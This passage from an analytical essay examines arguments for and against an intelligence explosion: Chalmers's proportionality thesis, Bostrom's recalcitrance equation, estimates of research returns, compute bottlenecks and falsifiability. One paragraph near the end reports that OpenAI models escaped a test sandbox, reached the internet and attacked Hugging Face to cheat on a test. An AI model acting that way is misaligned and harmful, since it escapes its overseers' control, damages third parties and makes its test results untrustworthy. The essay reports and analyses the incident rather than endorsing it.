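Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He thinks a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10 per cent. As an example, he says the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer where the average person would have designed "nothing of importance".

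Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that proportionality held in Turing's day, but they deny that it will keep holding through a long series of improvements, and one early case can't settle that dispute. Still, Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis, and Thorstad's objection doesn't show that it is false.

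Thorstad also points out that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If so, Turing's example doesn't show that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers had anticipated part of this. In his 2010 article he replaces "intelligence" with any capacity G that amplifies itself, so that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. Programming ability is one candidate. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, and that ability amplifies itself from there, it explodes whether or not anyone calls it intelligence.

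This answers the second objection as far as the argument's form goes, since no slide occurs if the same capacity appears on both sides. But the Turing example then no longer counts as evidence. As Thorstad says, it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed had any design ability, so nobody can say that they had proportionately more of it. Nor is it clear that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since his achievements suggest that it was huge. Better evidence would come from two AI systems, one more capable than the other at AI research. Researchers could have each design a successor and measure how much the successors differed in that ability.

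An explosion in programming ability would also matter only if it brought other abilities with it. Chalmers therefore adds a capacity H that people care about, such as doing science, and assumes that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. H may grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, and G grew by 10 per cent a generation, it would take 73 generations, compared with 49 if the two grew at the same rate. The system with G need not have H itself, since a program with no talent for biology might be able to design one that has it. Chalmers considers such links more plausible for science than for happiness, and leaves open how strong they are.

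### Chollet on brains and civilizations

Turing had a mathematical education, able colleagues and, in wartime, a government that paid for machines. Chollet bases an objection on such circumstances in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence depends on a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture, and that a better brain alone would achieve little. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and little to learn from. Even today, people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Improving only an AI's brain, he says, would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

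*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technology.

Yudkowsky answers Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly tests Chollet's reasoning by asking why it doesn't also show that humans can't greatly outperform chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the cleverest don't build rockets, yet people have walked on the Moon. He responds to the point about geniuses by arguing that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so his failure to take over the world is little evidence of what a machine that differed from us that much could do.

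Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Aaronson called the theorem trivial and its use here "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky explains why with a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

For a fair coin, this rule does no better than always putting the chance of heads at 50 per cent. For a biased coin, its estimate soon approaches the true chance, whichever way the coin leans. After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, it puts the chance of heads at about two in three. A rule that always puts it at 73 per cent is right only for coins with that bias. Neither rule does better across all conceivable sequences, but the first is more general in a world that contains biased coins. Like Leike and Hutter's proof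 that no system dominates any other, the theorem covers far more environments than people care about.

Chollet's better argument is that no individual could build a human-level machine. He says civilization will build it, and the machine will be no more able than one of us to build a successor by itself. This exposes a weakness in the early steps of Good's argument. The ultraintelligent machine surpasses "any man however clever", but its designers are thousands of people with laboratories, chip factories and one another's published work. If the machine is a better designer than each of them but a worse one than all of them together, which is possible, step 5 fails and the series never begins.

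Yudkowsky replies that single systems have already beaten the accumulated efforts of humanity. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned Go in three days by playing against itself and far surpassed human players, even though people have played the game for thousands of years. He also thinks that human groups combine their abilities badly. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people in a single game of chess, even though they coordinated their moves online and four chess masters led them.

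These cases refute the general claim that no single system can outdo a civilization. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because a Go program learns the exact result of every game with very little time or computing, while someone with a new idea for training an AI system may need many chips and several weeks to find out whether it works. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by suggesting that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. That would still be an enormous speedup, though both numbers are guesses.

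Defenders can repair step 5 by raising the threshold. The series would begin when AI systems, in as many copies as the hardware can run, design AI better than the whole human research community with all its tools. Chalmers gives a compatible answer to earlier critics who stressed embodiment and culture. He argues that if intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can give AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Chollet's objection then delays the start of an explosion without preventing it.

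Chollet also argues that civilization has been improving its own problem-solving for millennia with only linear results, so better brains will not change the pattern. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes any claim that self-improving systems never do. But exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion, and Yudkowsky himself separates slow feedback loops from fast ones, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. A feedback loop among machines might be of either kind, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it exists.

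### Walsh's arguments

Walsh distinguishes being good at a task from being able to get better at it, and he considers this one of the strongest arguments against the singularity. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but this had not improved the learning algorithms, which people still had to improve. He sees the same difference in people. They learn a new skill much more easily than they learn to learn better, and their average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century.

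Walsh directs this argument at Chalmers's claim that, soon after machine learning produces AI, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". That claim supports the step from AI to AI+, which people may carry out, as the word "we" suggests. The argument does bear on the step from AI+ to AI++, where machines have to make the improvements, and there it generalizes Thorstad's complaint about intelligence and design ability.

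Walsh's example is dated. Recognizing speech has little to do with AI research, but language models now write software, which is a large part of it. People are also a doubtful model for machines, because we can't copy our brains, change one part and compare the results. Engineers can do this with a program, and a capable enough program could do it too. Neither fact establishes proportionality, but both make self-improvement easier to imagine in machines than in people.

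Walsh's "fast thinking dog" argument is that faster chips won't by themselves make machines more intelligent, just as a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, collect replies to Walsh and judge his arguments "far from conclusive". One reply, from Bostrom, is that a machine thinking a million times faster than a person could do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. The argument and the reply are compatible, because speed would make a machine that can already design AI much more productive, even if it can't give a machine that ability.

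Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, when it is only one range on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice. Everitt and colleagues answer by citing the physicist Max Tegmark, who distinguishes three stages of life. Bacteria evolve their bodies and behaviour, people redesign their behaviour by learning, and an artificial mind could redesign its hardware as well. A simpler answer is that the human level matters because people do the designing now. Once machines do it better, human ability no longer limits progress. Walsh anticipates this answer and objects that it assumes we are intelligent enough to build a machine that can take over the work. The objection is fair against Good, who starts from such a machine, but Chalmers at least argues for the assumption in his first two premises.

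### How fast the gains would have to shrink

Thorstad's criticism of the Turing comparison, Chollet's point about individuals and Walsh's distinction between performing and improving all identify premises that defenders have yet to support. An explosion could still happen even if all three objections were correct. To rule one out, critics need to show that intelligence has a ceiling or that the gains from each improvement shrink too quickly to sustain an explosion.

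Walsh suggests several limits on how intelligent machines could become. Physical laws constrain any machine, and some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers help little. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that is twice as fast can handle only size n + 1 in the same time. But these limits apply to people too, and nobody has shown that designing a better AI is a problem of this kind. Walsh admits that many of these complexity results concern the worst case, while AI researchers usually look for methods that work well enough in practice. He sees little reason to think that the limit must be far above human intelligence, but he can't place it at the human level because he expects superhuman machines.

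The remaining objection is that returns may diminish. Walsh points out that if each improvement is half the previous one, a system may never do better than double its intelligence. In Chalmers's example, gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on compound to only about 21 per cent. Chalmers replies that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. In his 2012 reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would transform the world, but Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so this conclusion differs from the one he set out to prove.

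Halving is also an extreme case. Suppose again that the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than people, and that each later percentage gain is a fixed share of the one before.

| Each gain as a share of the previous one | Final intelligence, compared with people |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.2 times |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 times |
| 97 per cent | 26 times |
| 98 per cent | 131 times |
| 99 per cent | about 17,000 times |

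In every row returns diminish, so the proportionality thesis is false. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, the series reaches that level at 98 per cent, after about 144 generations, but falls well short at 97 per cent. A critic who shows that returns diminish has therefore refuted Chalmers's premise, but must also show how quickly they diminish to refute his conclusion.

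## Do research returns shrink too fast for an explosion?

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question of how fast the gains shrink into an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation is little more than a definition, and we can't draw conclusions from it without specifying how the two quantities change as the system becomes more intelligent.

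### An infinity in eighteen months

Bostrom's worked example, part of which Thorstad quotes, starts before the machine can contribute much to its own design. People apply a roughly constant effort, and the machine's capacity doubles every 18 months, a rate that Bostrom considers roughly in line with Moore's law plus advances in software. Let I be the machine's intelligence, starting at 1, and let k be the human effort. A steady doubling time means that I grows in proportion to itself. Constant effort can produce such growth only if recalcitrance is 1/I, so that a further unit of intelligence costs half as much effort once the machine is twice as intelligent. Then

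dI/dt = k ÷ (1/I) = kI,

and a doubling time of 18 months makes k equal to ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month.

Next, the machine joins in. Its own effort is proportional to its intelligence, kI, so the total effort is k(1 + I) and the equation becomes

dI/dt = k(1 + I)I.

The solution that starts from I = 1 is

I(t) = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)),

with t in months. Intelligence doubles when 2^(t/18) reaches 4/3, after 7.5 months. It reaches 10 after 15.5 months and 100 after 17.7, and the step from 100 to 1,000 takes a week. At 18 months the denominator is zero and intelligence is infinite.

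The machine's own effort isn't enough to produce this infinity. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the equation is dI/dt = k(1 + I) and the solution is

I(t) = 2 × 2^(t/18) − 1,

which is exponential growth and finite at every date. Bostrom himself notes this, as Thorstad points out. The table keeps the same k and the same rule for effort, and changes only how recalcitrance depends on intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Growth in the long run | Time to a thousandfold increase |
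|---|---|---|
| 1/I | infinite after 18 months | 18 months |
| 1/√I | infinite after 41 months | 39 months |
| constant | exponential | 13 years |
| √I | proportional to t² | 129 years |
| I | linear | about 2,150 years |

Bostrom therefore needs a reason to expect falling recalcitrance, and he suggests several. Someone who had emulated one human brain could simplify the emulation or add emulations of other people's brains. A system could read the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large and lasting. A comment in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the chapter, adds that unused hardware and unread text can be exploited only once, and that developers have probably done so already. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough,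 or that a system might become general enough to turn its reasoning on itself. Thorstad replies that these two suggestions restate the hypothesis without giving evidence for it. Bostrom's remaining argument appeals to Moore's law.

### Eighteen times the effort

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

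Thorstad cites similar declines in other fields. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues that machines would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher. He grants that machines could easily absorb existing discoveries, which people have to spend longer and longer learning.

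Thorstad concludes from the semiconductor figures that recalcitrance has been rising, and that growth would not even be exponential on Bostrom's own model. This doesn't follow, because Bloom's figure is the effort needed for a doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, and each doubling adds more units than the last. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold. Even with 18 times as much effort per doubling, each additional transistor took about 165,000 times less research at the end than at the start. Measured per transistor, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed, roughly as 1/I^0.8. With that rate in his equation, growth becomes infinite after about 23 months instead of 18.

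Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, is more serious. If each additional unit of intelligence requires doubling the hardware, then recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold, and Bostrom's equation gives growth that eventually becomes very slow. The same economic record therefore supports an explosion or rules it out, depending on whether progress is measured in hardware or intelligence.

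### Limits on chips and waiting for experiments

Physical limits are the easiest part of Thorstad's case to accept. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, crowding more of them together produces more heat than engineers can safely remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But these are limits on hardware, and Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an explosion that avoids them, in which AI systems improve only the software and the stock of chips stays the same. Software must have limits too, since every algorithm needs some computation to do useful work, but nobody has shown that today's programs are close to them.

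Bottlenecks affect software research too. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 90 reading, coding and analysing and 10 waiting for a computer to finish an experiment. If machines do the 90 days' work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so the whole runs only ten times as fast. In general, if a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

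times as fast. With p at 0.9 and s at 1,000, that is 9.9. A far more intelligent machine would raise s and change almost nothing. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and infers that even one process that resists improvement could hold up the whole cycle.

A tenfold gain would be large, but it would be a single jump, and an explosion requires the pace to go on rising. How low the ceiling is depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, for example by planning more carefully and running fewer experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for this. In his model a fixed human staff concentrates on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research cannot exceed

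1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the staff would achieve alone. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. When σ is zero, no amount of one task replaces any of another, and automating nine-tenths of the tasks gives the same tenfold limit as before. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370.

The limit also rises whenever AI takes over another task. When AI does 99 per cent of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold increase, even if σ is zero. So a bottleneck prevents an explosion only if the share of the work that AI can't do stops shrinking or shrinks too slowly. Thorstad gives reasons to expect that there will be some such work at any given time, but not that its share will stay the same.

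### The returns parameter

The most developed reply to Thorstad is *Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought. They accept that research gets harder and ask whether it gets harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. Their answer depends on what economists call the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

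Performance here means how much work developers can get from a fixed set of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling will take more effort than the last, because the easy improvements have already been made, but twice as many researchers are now working on it. If it takes less than twice as much effort as the last doubling, it will come sooner.

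| Returns (r) | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |

Research productivity falls in every row, yet progress accelerates in the first two. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the formula reaches infinity in under two years. Progress slows if r is 0.5, and the tenth doubling takes 256 years. Unlike Chalmers's proportionality thesis, this argument allows for diminishing returns. Bloom's eighteenfold fall therefore isn't decisive, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period while research effort doubled about four times, which puts r at around 5. Chip research still produced no explosion, partly because people did the research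 and denser chips did not create more people.

The argument assumes that twice as many copies of an AI researcher do twice as much research, which is doubtful. Copies of one system would share its blind spots, and a laboratory staffed entirely by them might keep pursuing the same bad idea. A defender can answer that the copies could specialize, and that a company would gladly duplicate its best engineer if it could, since each further person it hired would probably be less able than the last. This answer seems right for a few hundred copies, but it is much less clear for a few million.

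Adding more researchers also can't make up for a lack of ability indefinitely. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that treating research as a single pool of labour implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Both objections can also count in favour of an explosion, because if a more intelligent researcher is worth far more than several ordinary ones, growth in the number of researchers understates how much the machines would contribute.

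### What the estimates say

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's central case, AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of people working at leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

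Other researchers have used different fields and measures. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based their figure on computer vision, the recognition of objects in images. Tadepalli collected the results.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
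| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The one clear exception is the estimate for language models. Ho and Whitfill, who produced it, don't trust it much. They measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that every large language model now uses. They suspect that a broader count would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. They point out that economists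 designed the underlying model for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not for a laboratory whose workforce might grow a thousandfold.

The rate of software improvement is even less certain. Tadepalli pools four measurements of it. The highest, a 3.2-fold gain a year, is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after an allowance for cheaper hardware. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help more as models get larger. The part that didn't depend on size was only about 2.6-fold over the period, or 9 per cent a year. The value of r would be about 1.4 if the 3.2-fold figure alone were correct,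 and about 0.1 if the 9 per cent figure were.

This difference matters more for a software explosion than for ordinary forecasts, because a software explosion is supposed to happen without growth in the stock of chips. Companies bought far more chips throughout those years, so some of what looks like progress in software may be a by-product of larger machines. That part would slow if the stock stopped growing.

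Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires AI both to become cheaper to run fast enough and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. For the second condition, he estimates returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. This estimate assumes that METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days and that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people, a figure he infers from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. The estimate is probably too high, because METR chose tasks that it could score, and AI research may contain a larger share of long, vague work than a test suite does.

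He then drew random values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. He warns that the 49 per cent figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and some of that evidence is poor.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

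Even if all these estimates of r are right, an explosion could still fail, because research needs computing for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that a model driven by thinking alone will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter a good deal and software progress doesn't reduce the computing they need. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves experiments out. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at leading companies goes on computing. Using a standard formula in which computing and research labor can partly replace each other, they then cut the returns to a third. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1.

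In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power. If the two are good substitutes, a growing population of AI researchers can keep progress accelerating, provided r is high enough. If they are poor substitutes, the fixed supply of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers alone could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

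Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies used far more of it for each employee. Without adjustment, the data give an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that computing and labour are good substitutes. But the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the largest current models, and these became more expensive as the models grew. After allowing for this, Whitfill and Wu get −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

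So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions. We can't tell from the data which is right, partly because companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

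Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers could keep speeding them up. A laboratory could then repeat last year's experiments with less computing. But if it uses the saved computing to build a more capable model, a full-size experiment on the new model takes as much computing as one did before. The main question is therefore whether small experiments show what will work at full size. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and by checking which small-scale discoveries also work in large models. Only a few companies have enough chips for the second test.

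Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. A new generation of models can take months to train, and if no run could take less than two months, there could be at most six generations a year. Progress could then not become infinite on any particular date, though six large improvements in a year would still be very fast. Eth and Davidson think that laboratories could shorten the runs as algorithms improve, but that doing so would slow the acceleration somewhat.

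### A smaller explosion

Some defenders now argue for much less than Bostrom did. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 per cent chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into one. On the slower of METR's two trends, three years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 47, from two working days to more than four months. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but describes as credible a rapid change that matters for safety.

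This concedes a good deal to Thorstad, whose target is growth that lasts through many orders of magnitude. A burst that ran out after three or four years' worth of progress would confirm his view that returns diminish, but it could still leave governments with very little time to respond. The weak version needs far less evidence than the strong one, because r has to stay high for only a few doublings, and the initial jump from automating research helps even if r is below 1. The 60 per cent figure is less reliable because it depends on the same disputed estimates of r.

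### What laboratories measured in 2026

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research. According to Tadepalli, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute divided the company's model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each category by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic says its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the rating for any particular task.

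The increase is striking, but 26 per cent is still far from enough to cause an explosion. If that share of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. Even with Tadepalli's more generous assumption about substitution, it would run at most about 2.2 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's own report in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, similarly estimated that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

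Anthropic's index tracks the share of tasks that AI can take over. In Tadepalli's simulations, that share is usually not the weaker condition. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his model explodes, while knowing all five other quantities would remove 24 per cent. Laboratories could measure that rate only by recording how quickly the computing time needed for a fixed standard of research work falls on the same chips.

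## Can the hypothesis be shown to be false?

Some critics call the singularity hypothesis unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. If AI systems took over nearly all AI research and progress then continued at its old pace for ten years, most people would conclude that I. J. Good was wrong, but these critics suspect that defenders of the singularity would not.

### Popper's criterion

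In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it rules something out. A theory that fits whatever happens gives no reason to expect one thing more than another. Popper often cited general relativity, which implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 seconds of arc. The astronomers who photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun in 1919 might have found that it didn't. He contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who throws a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child, and noted that Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority.

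Popper accepted that an unfalsifiable claim can be true. Greek philosophers, for example, believed in atoms more than two thousand years before physicists could test the idea. Popper's criterion is also hard to apply to predictions with no deadline and to claims about probability, and the singularity hypothesis usually takes one of these forms.

However long we wait, we cannot refute the claim that there will be a superintelligence some day, because one could still appear later. The claim that there will never be one is falsifiable, since a single superintelligence would refute it. By Popper's criterion the denial is therefore the more scientific claim, but this follows from the logical form of the two claims and does not show which is true.

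Forecasts that give a probability raise a different problem, because a single outcome can't refute them. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent and the day is dry, the forecast may still have been sound. A long record can come close to refuting a forecaster. If someone makes twenty independent forecasts at 90 per cent and those probabilities are correct, the chance that ten or fewer come true is about 1 in 140,000. But a singularity would happen at most once, so nobody can build up a record of forecasting it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) raises a similar complaint about AI researchers who quote a probability of human extinction, saying that the researchers have no framework for assigning one. A correct forecast of extinction also couldn't be confirmed afterwards, because nobody would be alive to do so.

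A probability can still fall while we wait. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a singularity will ever happen at 80 per cent and thinks that, if it does, it is equally likely in each of the next hundred years. After t years without one, her estimate should be

0.8(1 − t/100) / (0.8(1 − t/100) + 0.2).

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a singularity within the next hundred years, spread evenly over that period. If none has occurred, her estimate that one will occur before the period ends should fall to 67 per cent after fifty years and 29 per cent after ninety. The wait counts against the hypothesis only because she fixed the period in advance. If she moves it forward each January, her estimate will never fall.

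### Dates, definitions and contrary evidence

Critics who call the hypothesis unfalsifiable may mean that its defenders give no date, that they don't define a singularity, or that they explain away any evidence against the hypothesis. A claim can have one of these faults without the others. For example, nobody knows when the next large asteroid will hit the Earth, but everyone would recognize the impact, and astronomers can estimate the risk from old craters. Someone who announces that the singularity has arrived has given a date but perhaps no definition. Von Foerster gave both, so we can say that his forecast failed.

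A defender can fix a missing date or definition by supplying one. Explaining away failed predictions is a more serious problem, because a date and a definition don't make the hypothesis testable if the defender won't count a failed prediction as evidence against it.

### The announcements of 2026

Sam Altman said of the singularity in July 2026, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January (Axios, 2026, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*). He cited recent AI results in mathematics and computer science as evidence (Live Science, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, placing humanity in the "foothills".

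In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the singularity. He then tried several definitions. If it means technology that has grown beyond human control, he argued, it hasn't arrived, because people can still switch the systems off. Nor have people merged with computers, as Kurzweil predicted, or lost all ability to predict the future. Marcus also listed ten things that a machine far better than every expert should be able to do, and found that present AI can do no more than two.

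Marcus's two objections don't fit together well, because if the announcement is false on every definition he tried, it was testable on every one of them. His better point is that Altman and Musk never chose a definition, so they can always reply that he tested the wrong one. Riemer and Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, deny that the word is vague. They use Vinge's definition, in which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. This definition is clearer, but "exceed human intelligence" requires deciding which abilities count, and self-improvement comes in degrees. Axios reports that people at the leading companies still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing.

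One disputed incident shows how much depends on the definition of the singularity. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned the attack. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping was only part of what a singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Marcus pointed out that a person had launched the test without the usual safeguards. Riemer and Peter, whom The Week quotes, blamed OpenAI's security. All of them accept that the break-in happened, and more facts about it would not settle whether it was a sign of the singularity.

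Altman's version is the hardest to test. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in a June 2025 blog post, which The Debrief covered in *We Are Past the Event Horizon*. He expected the change to be gentle, with wonders soon becoming routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if daily life can seem normal during a singularity, any new ability can count as another sign of it. Neither ordinary life nor upheaval would then be evidence against the claim. The claim could be tested if Altman meant only that AI will keep improving, but few critics of the singularity would deny that.

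Bostrom also spoke of an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. The Week quotes him as saying that a person who fell in would "glide over" the boundary while everything seemed the same as before. Eden, by contrast, had used the image to explain why people outside can't foresee what lies beyond a singularity. A point of no return may feel like nothing, as Bostrom says, but an astronaut who knew the black hole's mass and her distance from its centre could calculate whether she had crossed it. The horizon of a non-rotating black hole with the mass of the Sun, for instance, is about three kilometres from the centre. Defenders need a similar calculation for AI. They might use the returns to research, r, since a laboratory might find that r had passed 1 while daily life went on as usual. Bostrom himself treats the matter as observable. He sees the "first stirrings"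 of recursive self-improvement, but says that present AI can't keep learning, so that using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

### Brooks on magic

Even a clearly defined claim about future machines can't be tested if nobody knows what the machines would be unable to do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, made this point in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He imagined bringing Isaac Newton to the present and handing him an iPhone that glows, plays church music and shows him his own annotated *Principia*. Newton knew a great deal about light but nothing about electric power, so he wouldn't guess that the phone needs charging. He might also wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, because he couldn't work out its limits without knowing how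 it works.

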